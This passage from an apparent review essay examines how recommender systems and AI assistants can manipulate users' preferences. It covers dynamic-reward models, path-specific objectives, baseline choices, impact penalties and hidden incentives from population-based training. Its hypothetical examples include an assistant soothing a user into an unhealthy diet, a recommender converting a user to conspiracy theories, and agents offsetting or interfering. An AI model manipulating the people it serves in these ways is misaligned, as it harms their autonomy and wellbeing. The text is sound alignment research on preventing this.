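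Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues compared a penalty with a path-specific objective in the same simulator. A platform could also test both on consenting users by randomly assigning them to an ordinary, a penalised or a path-specific recommender and measuring their interests outside the platform over several months. If people with the path-specific recommender changed in harmful ways and those with the penalised one did not, that would be strong evidence for a penalty. If the path-specific group changed little, or no more than people who received random posts, there would be less reason to accept the penalty's side effects.

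The objection about new interests needs a separate test. In the simulation of Carroll and colleagues, nothing outside the feed systematically changed what users wanted, so the penalised recommender had no outside influence, such as a friend's, to undo. Researchers could add sudden changes of taste unrelated to the feed and see whether the penalised recommender reverses them faster than a path-specific one. They could also give some users a dormant interest that only good recommendations can bring out, and count how many discover it.

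## Deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count

Those experiments would show how much each recommender changes people, but somebody would still have to decide which changes were bad. Users may be glad of a recommendation whether it led them to take up pottery or to believe a conspiracy theory. On the third view, designers cannot avoid this judgment by redrawing the causal graph, because their choice of baseline determines which of a person's preferences the agent serves.

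Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their opening example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both instructions. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a poor diet and approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start.

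### A model in which a person's evaluations change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has states *S* and actions *A* as before, and adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition function

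$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

lets an action change the person as well as the world. Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps that occur when the person is in some other cognitive state. This allows people to object now to something they would enjoy once it had changed them.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. If it does nothing, Bob keeps or returns to his natural preferences.

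| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score by Bob's natural preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Score by Bob's influenced preferences | −100 | 100 |

Bob's natural preferences imply that the system should never show him the theories, even if he has come to believe them, while his influenced preferences imply that it should always show them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. More data about Bob would not resolve the ambiguity, because the designer in the model already knows what he would want in each cognitive state and what moves him between states.

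### Scoring by present or initial preferences

One obvious rule scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, since he is the one living through it. This gives the real-time reward, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks do roughly this, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing the theories every time earns −100 on the first step, while Bob still has his natural preferences, and 100 on each of the next two, for a total of 100. The gap grows with every further step, so the agent turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

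Influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response to any lower score from natural Bob, and the model sets no limit on this contest. This weakens a reply that someone who favours real-time reward might make, that natural Bob should have scored conversion far below −100 if it is so bad. Adding the scores also requires scores from different cognitive states to be comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the sum favours influence even though the person prefers inaction in both states. The person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced scores them at 25 and 20. Three steps of inaction total 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

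Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids the conversion. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he began using the system, showing him conspiracy theories always scores 100. If he later returns to his natural preferences, the agent shows him more theories to convert him back, whatever he now says he wants. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodic retraining may not free him, because he will keep asking for the theories as long as he believes them. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

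A path-specific objective has the same fault when its baseline assumes that preferences stay as they are. Using a forecast of how Bob would change without the system doesn't fix this if the agent gets a new forecast at every step, as it does in the training procedure of Farquhar and colleagues. In each forecast, Bob returns to his natural preferences at the next step. Because he is a believer now, showing him a theory now scores 100, and only later showings count against the agent. The agent therefore plans to stop at the next step, but when that step comes, it makes the same plan again. Carroll and colleagues find that an agent that replans in this way keeps showing him the theories.

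### Eight objectives

Two other examples test for different failures. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. In the other, a recommender can show news or clickbait. Users enjoy clickbait at first, but it makes them lose trust in the recommendations and get less out of them afterwards.

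Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for each example under eight objectives. In this table, Bob starts with his natural preferences:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News until the last step |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News |
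| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step if the agent did nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
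| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, with no later steps counted | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait while users still trust it |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Final reward gives an agent the most freedom to manipulate because it ignores any objections the person had earlier. The agent would convert Bob even if it could act only once, since the showing scores 100 under his final preferences and inaction scores 10 under his natural ones. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, in which people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

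Privileged reward works if the designer selects the right preferences, but selecting them is the ethical decision that the other objectives are meant to avoid. One candidate is what the person would want if fully informed, impartial and calm. Nobody can put a person in that condition and ask, and inferring the answer from ordinary feedback would require an accurate model of human error, which researchers do not have. Even if the designer selects well, satisfying the selected preferences can turn the person into someone who no longer has them, as happens with Derek's ambition.

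Carroll and colleagues propose two of the objectives, both cautious. One of them, constrained real-time reward, allows only policies under which the person's preferences develop as they would if the agent did nothing. In most of their examples, the best such policy is to do nothing.

ParetoUD allows the agent to influence people only when the influence is "unambiguously desirable", meaning that the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the agent chooses one that it could not improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would all say that staying stuck is worst, so the agent may persuade Taylor to become either.

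This test extends a condition that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it was good for them. Paul and Sunstein had required only approval afterwards, but a nudge that manipulated people into approving of it would pass. ParetoUD closes that gap but is very restrictive, because a single possible self who objects can block a policy. For example, Natural Bob objects to the theories, so the agent does nothing. The more ways a person could change, the more possible selves there are who might object.

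Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple, but one counterexample is enough to show that an objective is not safe in general. The examples do not show how often such cases would arise in real systems, and the researchers acknowledge that readers may disagree with them about which outcomes are undesirable.

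### Where path-specific objectives fit

Only initial reward and natural shifts reward correspond to path-specific objectives. Carroll and colleagues match initial reward to the agent that plans as if it would always keep its current reward function. They match natural shifts reward to Farquhar and colleagues' forecast of undisturbed preferences, and to the natural shift in the 2022 work on penalties. The match is inexact because, as with the penalty, the person's actual preferences still affect her actions.

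Path-specific agents would still behave badly in the two examples where these objectives fail. Without an assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition, so poetry scores highly under the forecast and the agent pushes him into it. His change of heart doesn't increase the agent's reward, so it counts as side-effect influence, but his becoming miserable doesn't reduce that reward either.

Leaving out changes in the user does more damage in the case of clickbait. An agent that maximises real-time reward over a long period avoids clickbait because disillusioned users bring it less reward. If the designer treats the user's whole cognitive state as delicate, the objective leaves out this disillusionment, and the agent no longer has that reason to avoid clickbait. The designer could fix this by treating trust as something the agent may influence, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty to the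 platform. But the designer would then be deciding which changes in a person the agent may benefit from, and the causal graph does not determine which ones those should be.

### How far ahead the agent plans

Some researchers have suggested giving systems short planning horizons instead. This prevents some influence, because an agent that plans two steps ahead cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten. The agent also has less time to benefit from a change. Over two steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Conversion becomes worthwhile only if the agent plans at least three steps ahead.

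Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for models with two cognitive states and no randomness, where the agent's influence on the person cannot be undone. If the long-run average of real-time reward can be higher after the influence than without it, influence is optimal for any agent that plans far enough ahead.

A short horizon does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, and later harms can go uncounted. A myopic recommender chooses clickbait because its objective leaves out the loss of trust that follows. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a longer horizon might also reward encouraging addiction, so preventing one kind of influence may introduce another.

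It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. It picks one video at a time, but the prediction depends on what it will show next. Each time engineers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version and deploy the result, the recommender gets better at planning whole sessions. If the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the policy that long-term reinforcement learning would find. Carroll and colleagues caution that the effect in practice is unknown, because predictions are imperfect and users keep changing.

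### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, even for times when she would be tired.

Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's, and the trainer's actions change her just as the theories change him. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want a system to convert Bob. A rule that uses only the states, actions and scores can't do both, because these are the same in the two cases. A system that optimizes real-time reward would influence both people, while one that follows ParetoUD would influence neither.

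One objection is that the model omits what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the theories are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that designers could ever elicit and represent everything that matters. They also point out that the intuition about Diana can be challenged. She may have good reason to want some peace, in which case the trainer would be paternalistic.

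The example suggests that causal structure alone can't determine which preferences should count. A causal graph of Bob's situation has the same nodes and arrows as one of Diana's. If the designer removes the effect through preferences from both, the agent leaves Bob alone, but it also leaves Diana on the sofa when she is tired. To build a trainer that nudges her, someone has to decide that her energised preferences take priority over her tired ones.

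### What defenders of causal designs can reply

A defender can answer that path-specific objectives are meant to ensure that an agent gains nothing by changing people, not to identify a person's best preferences. In Bob's case, they do this without requiring anyone at the company to judge conspiracy theories. Derek's case is also a weaker objection than it seems, because the assistant helps him do what he already wants most and doesn't trick him into wanting poetry. That may be bad advice, but it is hard to call it manipulation.

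Part of the disagreement is about the word "incentive". Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward functions develop differently from how they would under inaction. Under their definition, even an agent whose only goal was to act as randomly as possible would have an incentive to influence people if its random actions happened to change them. Instrumental control incentives do not cover such accidental influence, so designers who remove only instrumental control incentives are relying on people's preferences being stable. Carroll and colleagues doubt that preferences are stable in many real domains.

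The defence answers the charge that causal designs achieve nothing, since real-time reward and final reward would both convert Bob, but it does not show that the designs are neutral. A baseline gives priority to the preferences people have before the system acts, or would have had without it, and that serves Charlie badly if he needs help to escape those preferences.

### Judging the change itself

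Some recent proposals accept that designers must judge changes in preferences, and suggest how to do it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes "legitimate" changes in a user's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from "illegitimate" ones that it might ignore. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed views, developers could reweight the training data to account for the change. If the answers merely fluctuate, training methods that tolerate noise would be more suitable. Developers might also disregard a change that happened because the user stopped considering all the information in front of them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system has induced from serving a commitment that is informed, open to revision and endorsed by the person on reflection.

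Kanwal and Tran turn ideas of this kind into constraints on an agent. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes its test. In their proposal, called Constructive Alignment, the agent tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being but may use only policies that satisfy certain meta-preferences, which are higher-level requirements on how a system may change someone. One is the limit on how far and how fast preferences may shift. They suggest four others:

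- Inner coherence: the agent should not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures the conflict between these layers at each step, the total $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t)$ must stay below a tolerance, where γ can give distant conflict less weight.
- Reflective endorsement: when the person looks back with the preferences she has at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a tolerance.
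- Epistemic integrity: the agent must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the agent is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement would stop an assistant from pushing Derek into a life he would regret. Like final reward, it would not protect Bob, because he approves of his conversion once it has happened. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob if the theories are false, and it would let the trainer nudge Diana as long as the trainer did not mislead her. It can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the eight objectives could not, because it depends on whether what the system tells them is true, which the scores leave out.

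Alice's case is harder. Epistemic integrity would rule out the assistant soothing her with false claims about her diet. But if it only taught her to worry less, inner coherence might even count in its favour, because she no longer feels torn about what she eats.

Kanwal and Tran present a framework without experiments. They leave open how to separate the layers of preference, how much conflict or influence to tolerate, and which baseline to use. They regard these as partly ethical choices that designers should make openly. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention helps limit manipulation but fails people whose preferences were already developing towards addiction or violence. Protecting such a person's agency may require the system to intervene.

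## What the person would have wanted otherwise: choosing the baseline

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open. A path-specific objective depends on that choice even more than a penalty does, because the agent learns to serve the baseline preferences themselves.

Suppose a girl joined a video platform when she was ten and is now twelve. The platform is planning next year's recommendations for her and can promote cartoons, science or music. These are the clicks it would get per ten videos under four baselines:

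| Tastes used to score the plan | Cartoons | Science | Music | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those she had when she joined | 8 | 3 | 2 | Cartoons |
| Those she has today | 5 | 6 | 4 | Science |
| Those she would have next year if she changed as children her age usually do | 2 | 6 | 7 | Music |
| Those she would have after a year of videos that the platform's editors picked, mostly about science | 3 | 8 | 5 | Science |

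In all four cases the agent gains nothing by changing her tastes. But it shows her cartoons in one case and music in another.

### Two formal requirements

Any baseline must meet the two requirements from the training procedure. The value that replaces the delicate state, which Farquhar and colleagues write as $\bar z$, must not depend on the policy being trained. It also must not depend on any descendant of the action, meaning any variable reachable from the action by a directed path.

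Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tried to keep simulated recommenders from benefiting from their own influence on users by moving each one to a different set of users at every step. But each recommender returned to the same users after a fixed number of steps, so, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, this only weakened the incentive to influence them.

The baseline must not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard convergence proofs assume that the same action in the same state always earns the same expected reward. That assumption fails if every policy update changes the baseline. Using that policy is also risky in practice, because if the recommender starts to favour angry videos, a forecast based on its own policy will describe users who have come to like them, which makes those videos score better.

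### Three ways to fill in the missing preferences

Farquhar and colleagues give a formula for each of their three kinds of default. At step *t*, the designer needs a value for the delicate state *n* steps later:

| Option | Value used | What the designer needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A trusted default policy $\bar\pi$ and a simulator of how people respond to it | The default's own influence becomes part of the baseline |
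| State baseline | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | A rule $\hat p$ for how preferences usually change | The person may not change in the usual way |
| Fixed state | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of her preferences | It misses every later change, including good ones |

To sample from $p_{\bar\pi}$, the designer starts a simulated copy of the user in her present state, lets the default policy act, samples the next state, and repeats this *n* times. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option and regard the other two as heuristics.

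The formula for the fixed state uses the user's current preferences, but in their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used her preferences from the start of the simulation. The difference between these baselines grows with every step.

The same experiment compared all three options. The default policy picked articles at random, and the state rule assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step. All three reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline marginally ahead, and none added more than 15% to training time. The choice could still matter for real people, because the simulated users' preferences changed slowly and only in response to what the recommender showed them, not through outside events such as going to school or moving house.

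### What research on side effects found

Researchers who study side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room, also have to choose a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds. The agents earned a task reward minus a penalty for differences from the baseline, measured, for example, by how many situations the agent could no longer bring about.

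The first baseline is the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent could reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it touched the dish. Eating the sushi would make the starting state impossible to restore, so under two of the three penalties, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A recommender interferes in the same way when it wins a user back from an interest her friend introduced.

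The second baseline is inaction, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi, so the agent leaves it alone. But in another test the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken under inaction, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back. This is called offsetting. A penalised recommender might similarly introduce someone to pottery, collect the clicks, and then steer her away from pottery.

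The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in its last step. The agent is penalised for each change once, when it makes it, so it has no reason to undo the change later, though sometimes it should. In a 2020 post that Flo summarised for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Krakovna describes a car that accelerates towards its destination and will run over a pedestrian at a red light unless it brakes. The penalty for the predicted collision applies when the car accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. By the time the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by stopping.

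Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that the available baselines either permit all offsetting or prevent all of it. A designer wants some offsetting, such as the agent closing the front door after it leaves for the shops, but does not want the agent to put the vase back on the belt. They add that doing nothing can itself be dangerous, for example when an agent is driving on a motorway. A bad default can also leave smaller harms unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

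Interference and offsetting happen because a penalised agent gains by moving the world towards its baseline. An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing by moving a person's preferences in any direction, so it has neither problem with respect to those preferences. But the weaknesses of the baselines show up in a different form:

| Baseline | Failure with a penalty | Failure with a path-specific objective |
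|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Undoes changes that other people caused | Serves preferences the person has outgrown |
| Inaction since the start | Undoes the good it has done | Serves a forecast that becomes less reliable each year |
| Stepwise inaction | Has no reason to undo delayed harm | Serves whatever preferences its earlier actions left behind |

All three formulas of Farquhar and colleagues start from the current state $z_t$, so they share the weakness in the last row.

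### Resetting the baseline at every step

Suppose a news app shows a user one political video a day, either a calm report or a heated debate. A report scores 5 and a debate scores 4 + 2*x*, where *x* is her taste for political argument and starts at 0. Every political video, calm or heated, raises *x* by 0.1 as a side effect.

If the app freezes her tastes at their current value each day, the baseline is *x* = 0 on the first day, 0.1 on the second, and 1.0 after ten videos. Reports score higher until *x* passes 0.5, so the app switches to debates on the seventh day, when a debate scores 5.2. The app never had an incentive to make her more argumentative. Each day's calculation used the taste that the earlier videos had produced as its baseline, so none of the calculations counted the total change of 1.0.

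A limit on change would also miss the gradual shift if the baseline reset each day. Suppose the designer forbids any action that leaves her more than 0.2 from the baseline. Each video moves her by only 0.1, so every video is allowed under a daily reset. If the baseline is fixed at the start, the third video breaks the rule.

A system with a path-specific objective that always used *x* = 0 would keep showing her reports. But suppose she is elected to the town council, and her work there raises *x* by 0.6. Debates would now suit her better even if she had never used the app, since they would score 5.2. Under the fixed baseline they would still score 4, however long she serves.

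After ten videos and the election, her taste is 1.6. Without the app it would have been 0.6, but the resetting baseline uses 1.6 and the fixed baseline uses 0. To find the 0.6, the designer would have to know how much of the change came from the council, and can't work that out from her clicks on political videos.

One compromise is to reset the baseline less often. In the post that Flo summarised, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward, provided that rewards are rare. A recommender earns a reward with every click, so this rule would reset its baseline almost constantly. A platform could instead reset the baseline after a user has spent a few months away from it. The rest of the user's life would then have time to affect her tastes, although some of the platform's influence might last through the break.

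Resetting can also make an agent's plans inconsistent. The system that kept showing Bob conspiracy theories always planned to stop at the next step. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) also found inconsistent plans in agents with impact penalties, but he traced them to an optimisation inside the penalty, over the policies the agent could follow, and not to the reset. The reset alone is enough to cause the problem in Bob's case, which involves no such optimisation.

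### Whether any baseline is neutral

Choosing a default that leaves people alone does not let a designer avoid these judgments. In the discussion of the post that Flo summarised, Krakovna says that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen. It is used to avoid penalising the agent for effects it did not cause. A path-specific objective also uses the baseline to set the preferences that the agent tries to satisfy, so a default that would have been bad for someone determines what the agent offers her.

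Random recommendations aren't neutral, even though nobody chooses them. In a simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, a completely random policy still changed users' preferences, because users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Carroll and colleagues, who used random recommendations as a baseline in their work on penalties, ideally wanted to know how a user's preferences would develop if she had access to everything on the platform, could take it all in, and had full control over how she changed. No such user exists, so they settled for random items, which at least remove the recommender's choices. A random feed still depends on the mixture of items on the platform, so if half the videos there are celebrity gossip, half the feed will be too.

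Users may also arrive with preferences that another system has already shaped. Carroll and colleagues estimate existing users' initial preferences for this reason, but their method can't remove influence from before the platform's records begin. If the news app's user had arrived at *x* = 1 because a rival app had shown her debates for a year, even the baseline fixed at the start would use 1. This could cause the reward lock-in described in the previous section.

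No baseline is neutral, but a designer can combine several. If the platform averages the four rows of the girl's table, science scores 5.75 while cartoons and music each score 4.5. The average satisfies both formal requirements as long as each baseline does, so it gives the agent no new incentive to change her. Averaging hedges against a poor choice of baseline, but someone still has to decide which baselines to include and how to weight them.

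### Evidence from users who do not get recommendations

A platform could estimate how people's preferences would have changed naturally by withholding recommendations from a random group of users and measuring the group's average change. This estimate would not rely on a simulator, but it would depend on whether those users had already used the recommender.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

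Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made political opinions more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on these opinions. The switch did not significantly change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side in either group.

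Gauthier and colleagues found a partial explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off, so it still partly shaped their chronological feeds. If X had tested only people already using the algorithm, who made up 76% of the sample, it might have concluded that the algorithm had no effect on political opinions and that these users' current opinions were a fair baseline.

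A better comparison group would be new users who had never received recommendations. Even the people in this study who started on the chronological feed had chosen that setting, so they may respond to the algorithm differently from other users.

A comparison group of new users would still have limits. Since each user is in only one group, the comparison would show how people change on average, not what a particular person would have wanted. Members of the comparison group may also see recommended posts that friends pass on. And the comparison cannot show whether a change that recommendations cause is bad.

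### Evidence from what users say later

A platform could check whether a change was good by asking users some months later whether they are glad of it. This uses the judgment of the person who has to live with the change, and it can reveal regret that doesn't show up in clicks. But the influence may also have caused the approval. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice would write a good review of the assistant that soothed her worries about her diet.

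Regret is therefore more informative than approval. If people whom a system has changed still wish it had left them alone, its influence probably didn't cause that regret. When they approve, the platform could also describe the change to similar people in the group without recommendations and ask whether they would want it. The recommender wouldn't have influenced this second group's answers, but they would be judging an interest they had never had. For example, someone who has never tried pottery may see no reason to want an interest in it.

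## Whether it is enough that the agent does not aim at influence

A good baseline determines which preferences an agent serves, but the posts the agent recommends still reach real users and change their tastes. A path-specific objective gives the agent no incentive to cause or prevent these changes, while critics such as Carroll and colleagues want a system that avoids the harmful ones.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argue in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that indifference is often better than protection, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument or see new evidence. Most of the critics would agree, but they doubt that an indifferent agent would do little harm.

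### Stability

Whether indifference is enough depends on the people involved. It is enough if the delicate state is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet. If people's preferences are like this, an agent that is not looking for ways to manipulate them will probably not find any by accident.

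The paper also makes a comparison with computer security. Some websites make users type a phrase such as "Delete my_repo" before they can delete a project. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, who can type the phrase too. A secret password would protect against both. Path-specific objectives suit a state that has only the first kind of protection, so that accidents rarely harm it but an agent that set out to harm it could.

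Stability is harder to prove than instability, because one example of ordinary behaviour harming a state is enough to prove that the state is unstable. Since the state is manipulable, some sequence of actions harms it, and an agent with a harmless aim might take that sequence for other reasons. A designer can therefore show at most that this is unlikely, given what the agent does and how people respond to it. Farquhar and colleagues call proving stability an open challenge, and add that earlier designs of the same kind also needed to assume stability but did not acknowledge it.

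### When the best post is also the one that changes people

In the example of cats and pandas, the path-specific agent left the user's tastes unchanged because she initially preferred cats. Suppose instead that she clicks her first panda link with probability 0.55. As before, she clicks each cat link with probability 0.5, and one panda post makes her click every later panda link. Under her initial tastes, five panda posts would get 0.55 + 0.55² + 0.55³ + 0.55⁴ + 0.55⁵ ≈ 1.16 clicks on average, while five cat posts would still get 0.97. The agent therefore shows pandas, and 55% of users click the first link and become fond of them.

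The objective gives the agent no credit for this change, so it counts only 1.16 clicks per visit, although the platform receives 2.75 on average. But the agent would have chosen pandas even if the posts had changed nobody, so leaving the change out of the objective does not affect the agent's choice.

Let *q* be the probability that a user clicks her first panda link. An agent that maximises clicks shows pandas whenever *q* is above about 0.19, because 5*q* is then more than 0.97. A path-specific agent shows them only when *q* is above 0.5. The path-specific objective therefore protects users from becoming fond of pandas when *q* is between 0.19 and 0.5, but not when *q* is higher. Few people would mind about pandas, but by the same calculation a path-specific agent would show users a false rumour if they were slightly more likely to click on it than on a cat video.

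When *q* is 0.55, the path-specific agent has no instrumental control incentive over users' fondness for pandas, but it does have an impact incentive, because pursuing its reward leads it to affect that fondness. A designer can rule out side effects from the graph alone only if no directed path leads from the real posts to real preferences, and in a recommender there is always such a path.

Side effects do less harm if they are as likely to go one way as the other. Suppose an agent chooses posts for clicks, and each post moves the user's political views one step to the left or right. If the direction is unrelated to how much she wants to click, then after 100 posts she will usually be within 20 steps of where she started. But if 70% of the posts she most wants to click move her to the right, she will end up about 40 steps to the right, even though the agent is just as indifferent to her views.

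Farquhar and colleagues describe the second case in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a delicate state shares mutual information with the reward, an agent may influence that state systematically without any incentive to do so. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting, given her current view of the world, would also radicalise her.

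### A simulation in which good predictions change people

Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender has this property. At each step, a user of some type visits a news site, and a small neural network chooses which type of article to put at the top. This makes users of the visitor's type more interested in that type of article, because people tend to find a story more credible once they have seen it. It also makes them more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them.

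Krueger and colleagues asked whether a learning algorithm could bring out an incentive to change users even if its objective stayed the same. Their network learned to predict clicks one step at a time, so it received no credit for making later users more predictable. They call such an incentive "hidden" when changing users would improve the network's performance but the network behaves as if it would not.

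They then added population-based training, which trains many networks side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. They used 20 networks and made replacements every ten steps. Ten steps are long enough for a network to benefit from changing its users, so selection favours networks that change them. With selection, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed sooner and further. Higher accuracy does not fully explain the larger changes, because among equally accurate networks, those trained with selection changed users more once accuracy passed 60%. Below 60%, they changed users less.

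A company might try several versions of its recommender and keep the one with the most clicks after a month. This choice would favour versions that had made users easier to please, even if engineers had trained every version with a path-specific objective. To avoid this, the company would also have to use a baseline when scoring the versions.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It moves each network to different users at every step, so that another network benefits from any change it causes in them. They first tried it on a simple game in which an agent can cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the agent's present reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that maximizes only its present reward should always defect, and ordinary training on present rewards produced agents that did. Adding selection often made them cooperate, and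 context swapping reduced cooperation almost to its original level.

In the same game, Q-learning still settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to consider only the present reward and was used without any selection. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. The algorithm therefore credited the present action with points that the previous action had earned. A designer who removes an incentive from the objective also has to check that the learning algorithm does not bring back the behaviour.

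Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the copies of the environment diverge over time, because each network changes the users it interacts with, and the next network then receives those changed users.

Farquhar and colleagues then tried path-specific objectives in the same simulator, with ten types of user, ten types of article and 20 recommenders. They ran it for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. The recommenders still learned from real clicks. The researchers applied the path-specific objective at the selection stage by recalculating each recommender's score as if users' interests had the values given by the baseline. They used the three baselines described earlier.

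All three reduced the drift in users' interests, as intended. The recommenders were about as accurate as with ordinary training, and loyalty changed at about the same rate.

But interests still drifted. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows a user the same type of article, and in this simulator she likes it more each time she sees it. Context swapping slowed the recommenders' learning at first, and users' interests drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, because training on varied users kept them from fitting one group too closely, and the drift increased. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

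The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining drift was harmful. The researchers did not know what desirable behaviour towards people's preferences would be, so, unlike in the barging problem, they had no "oracle" return to judge by. The simulator also cannot show that real preferences are unstable, since its users change by design, as Krueger and colleagues stress.

### A simulation in which the agent must show people what they dislike

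In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a different way people might change. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Left-wing users who see a right-wing post become more likely to click left-wing posts afterwards, and right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, though they simplified it greatly.

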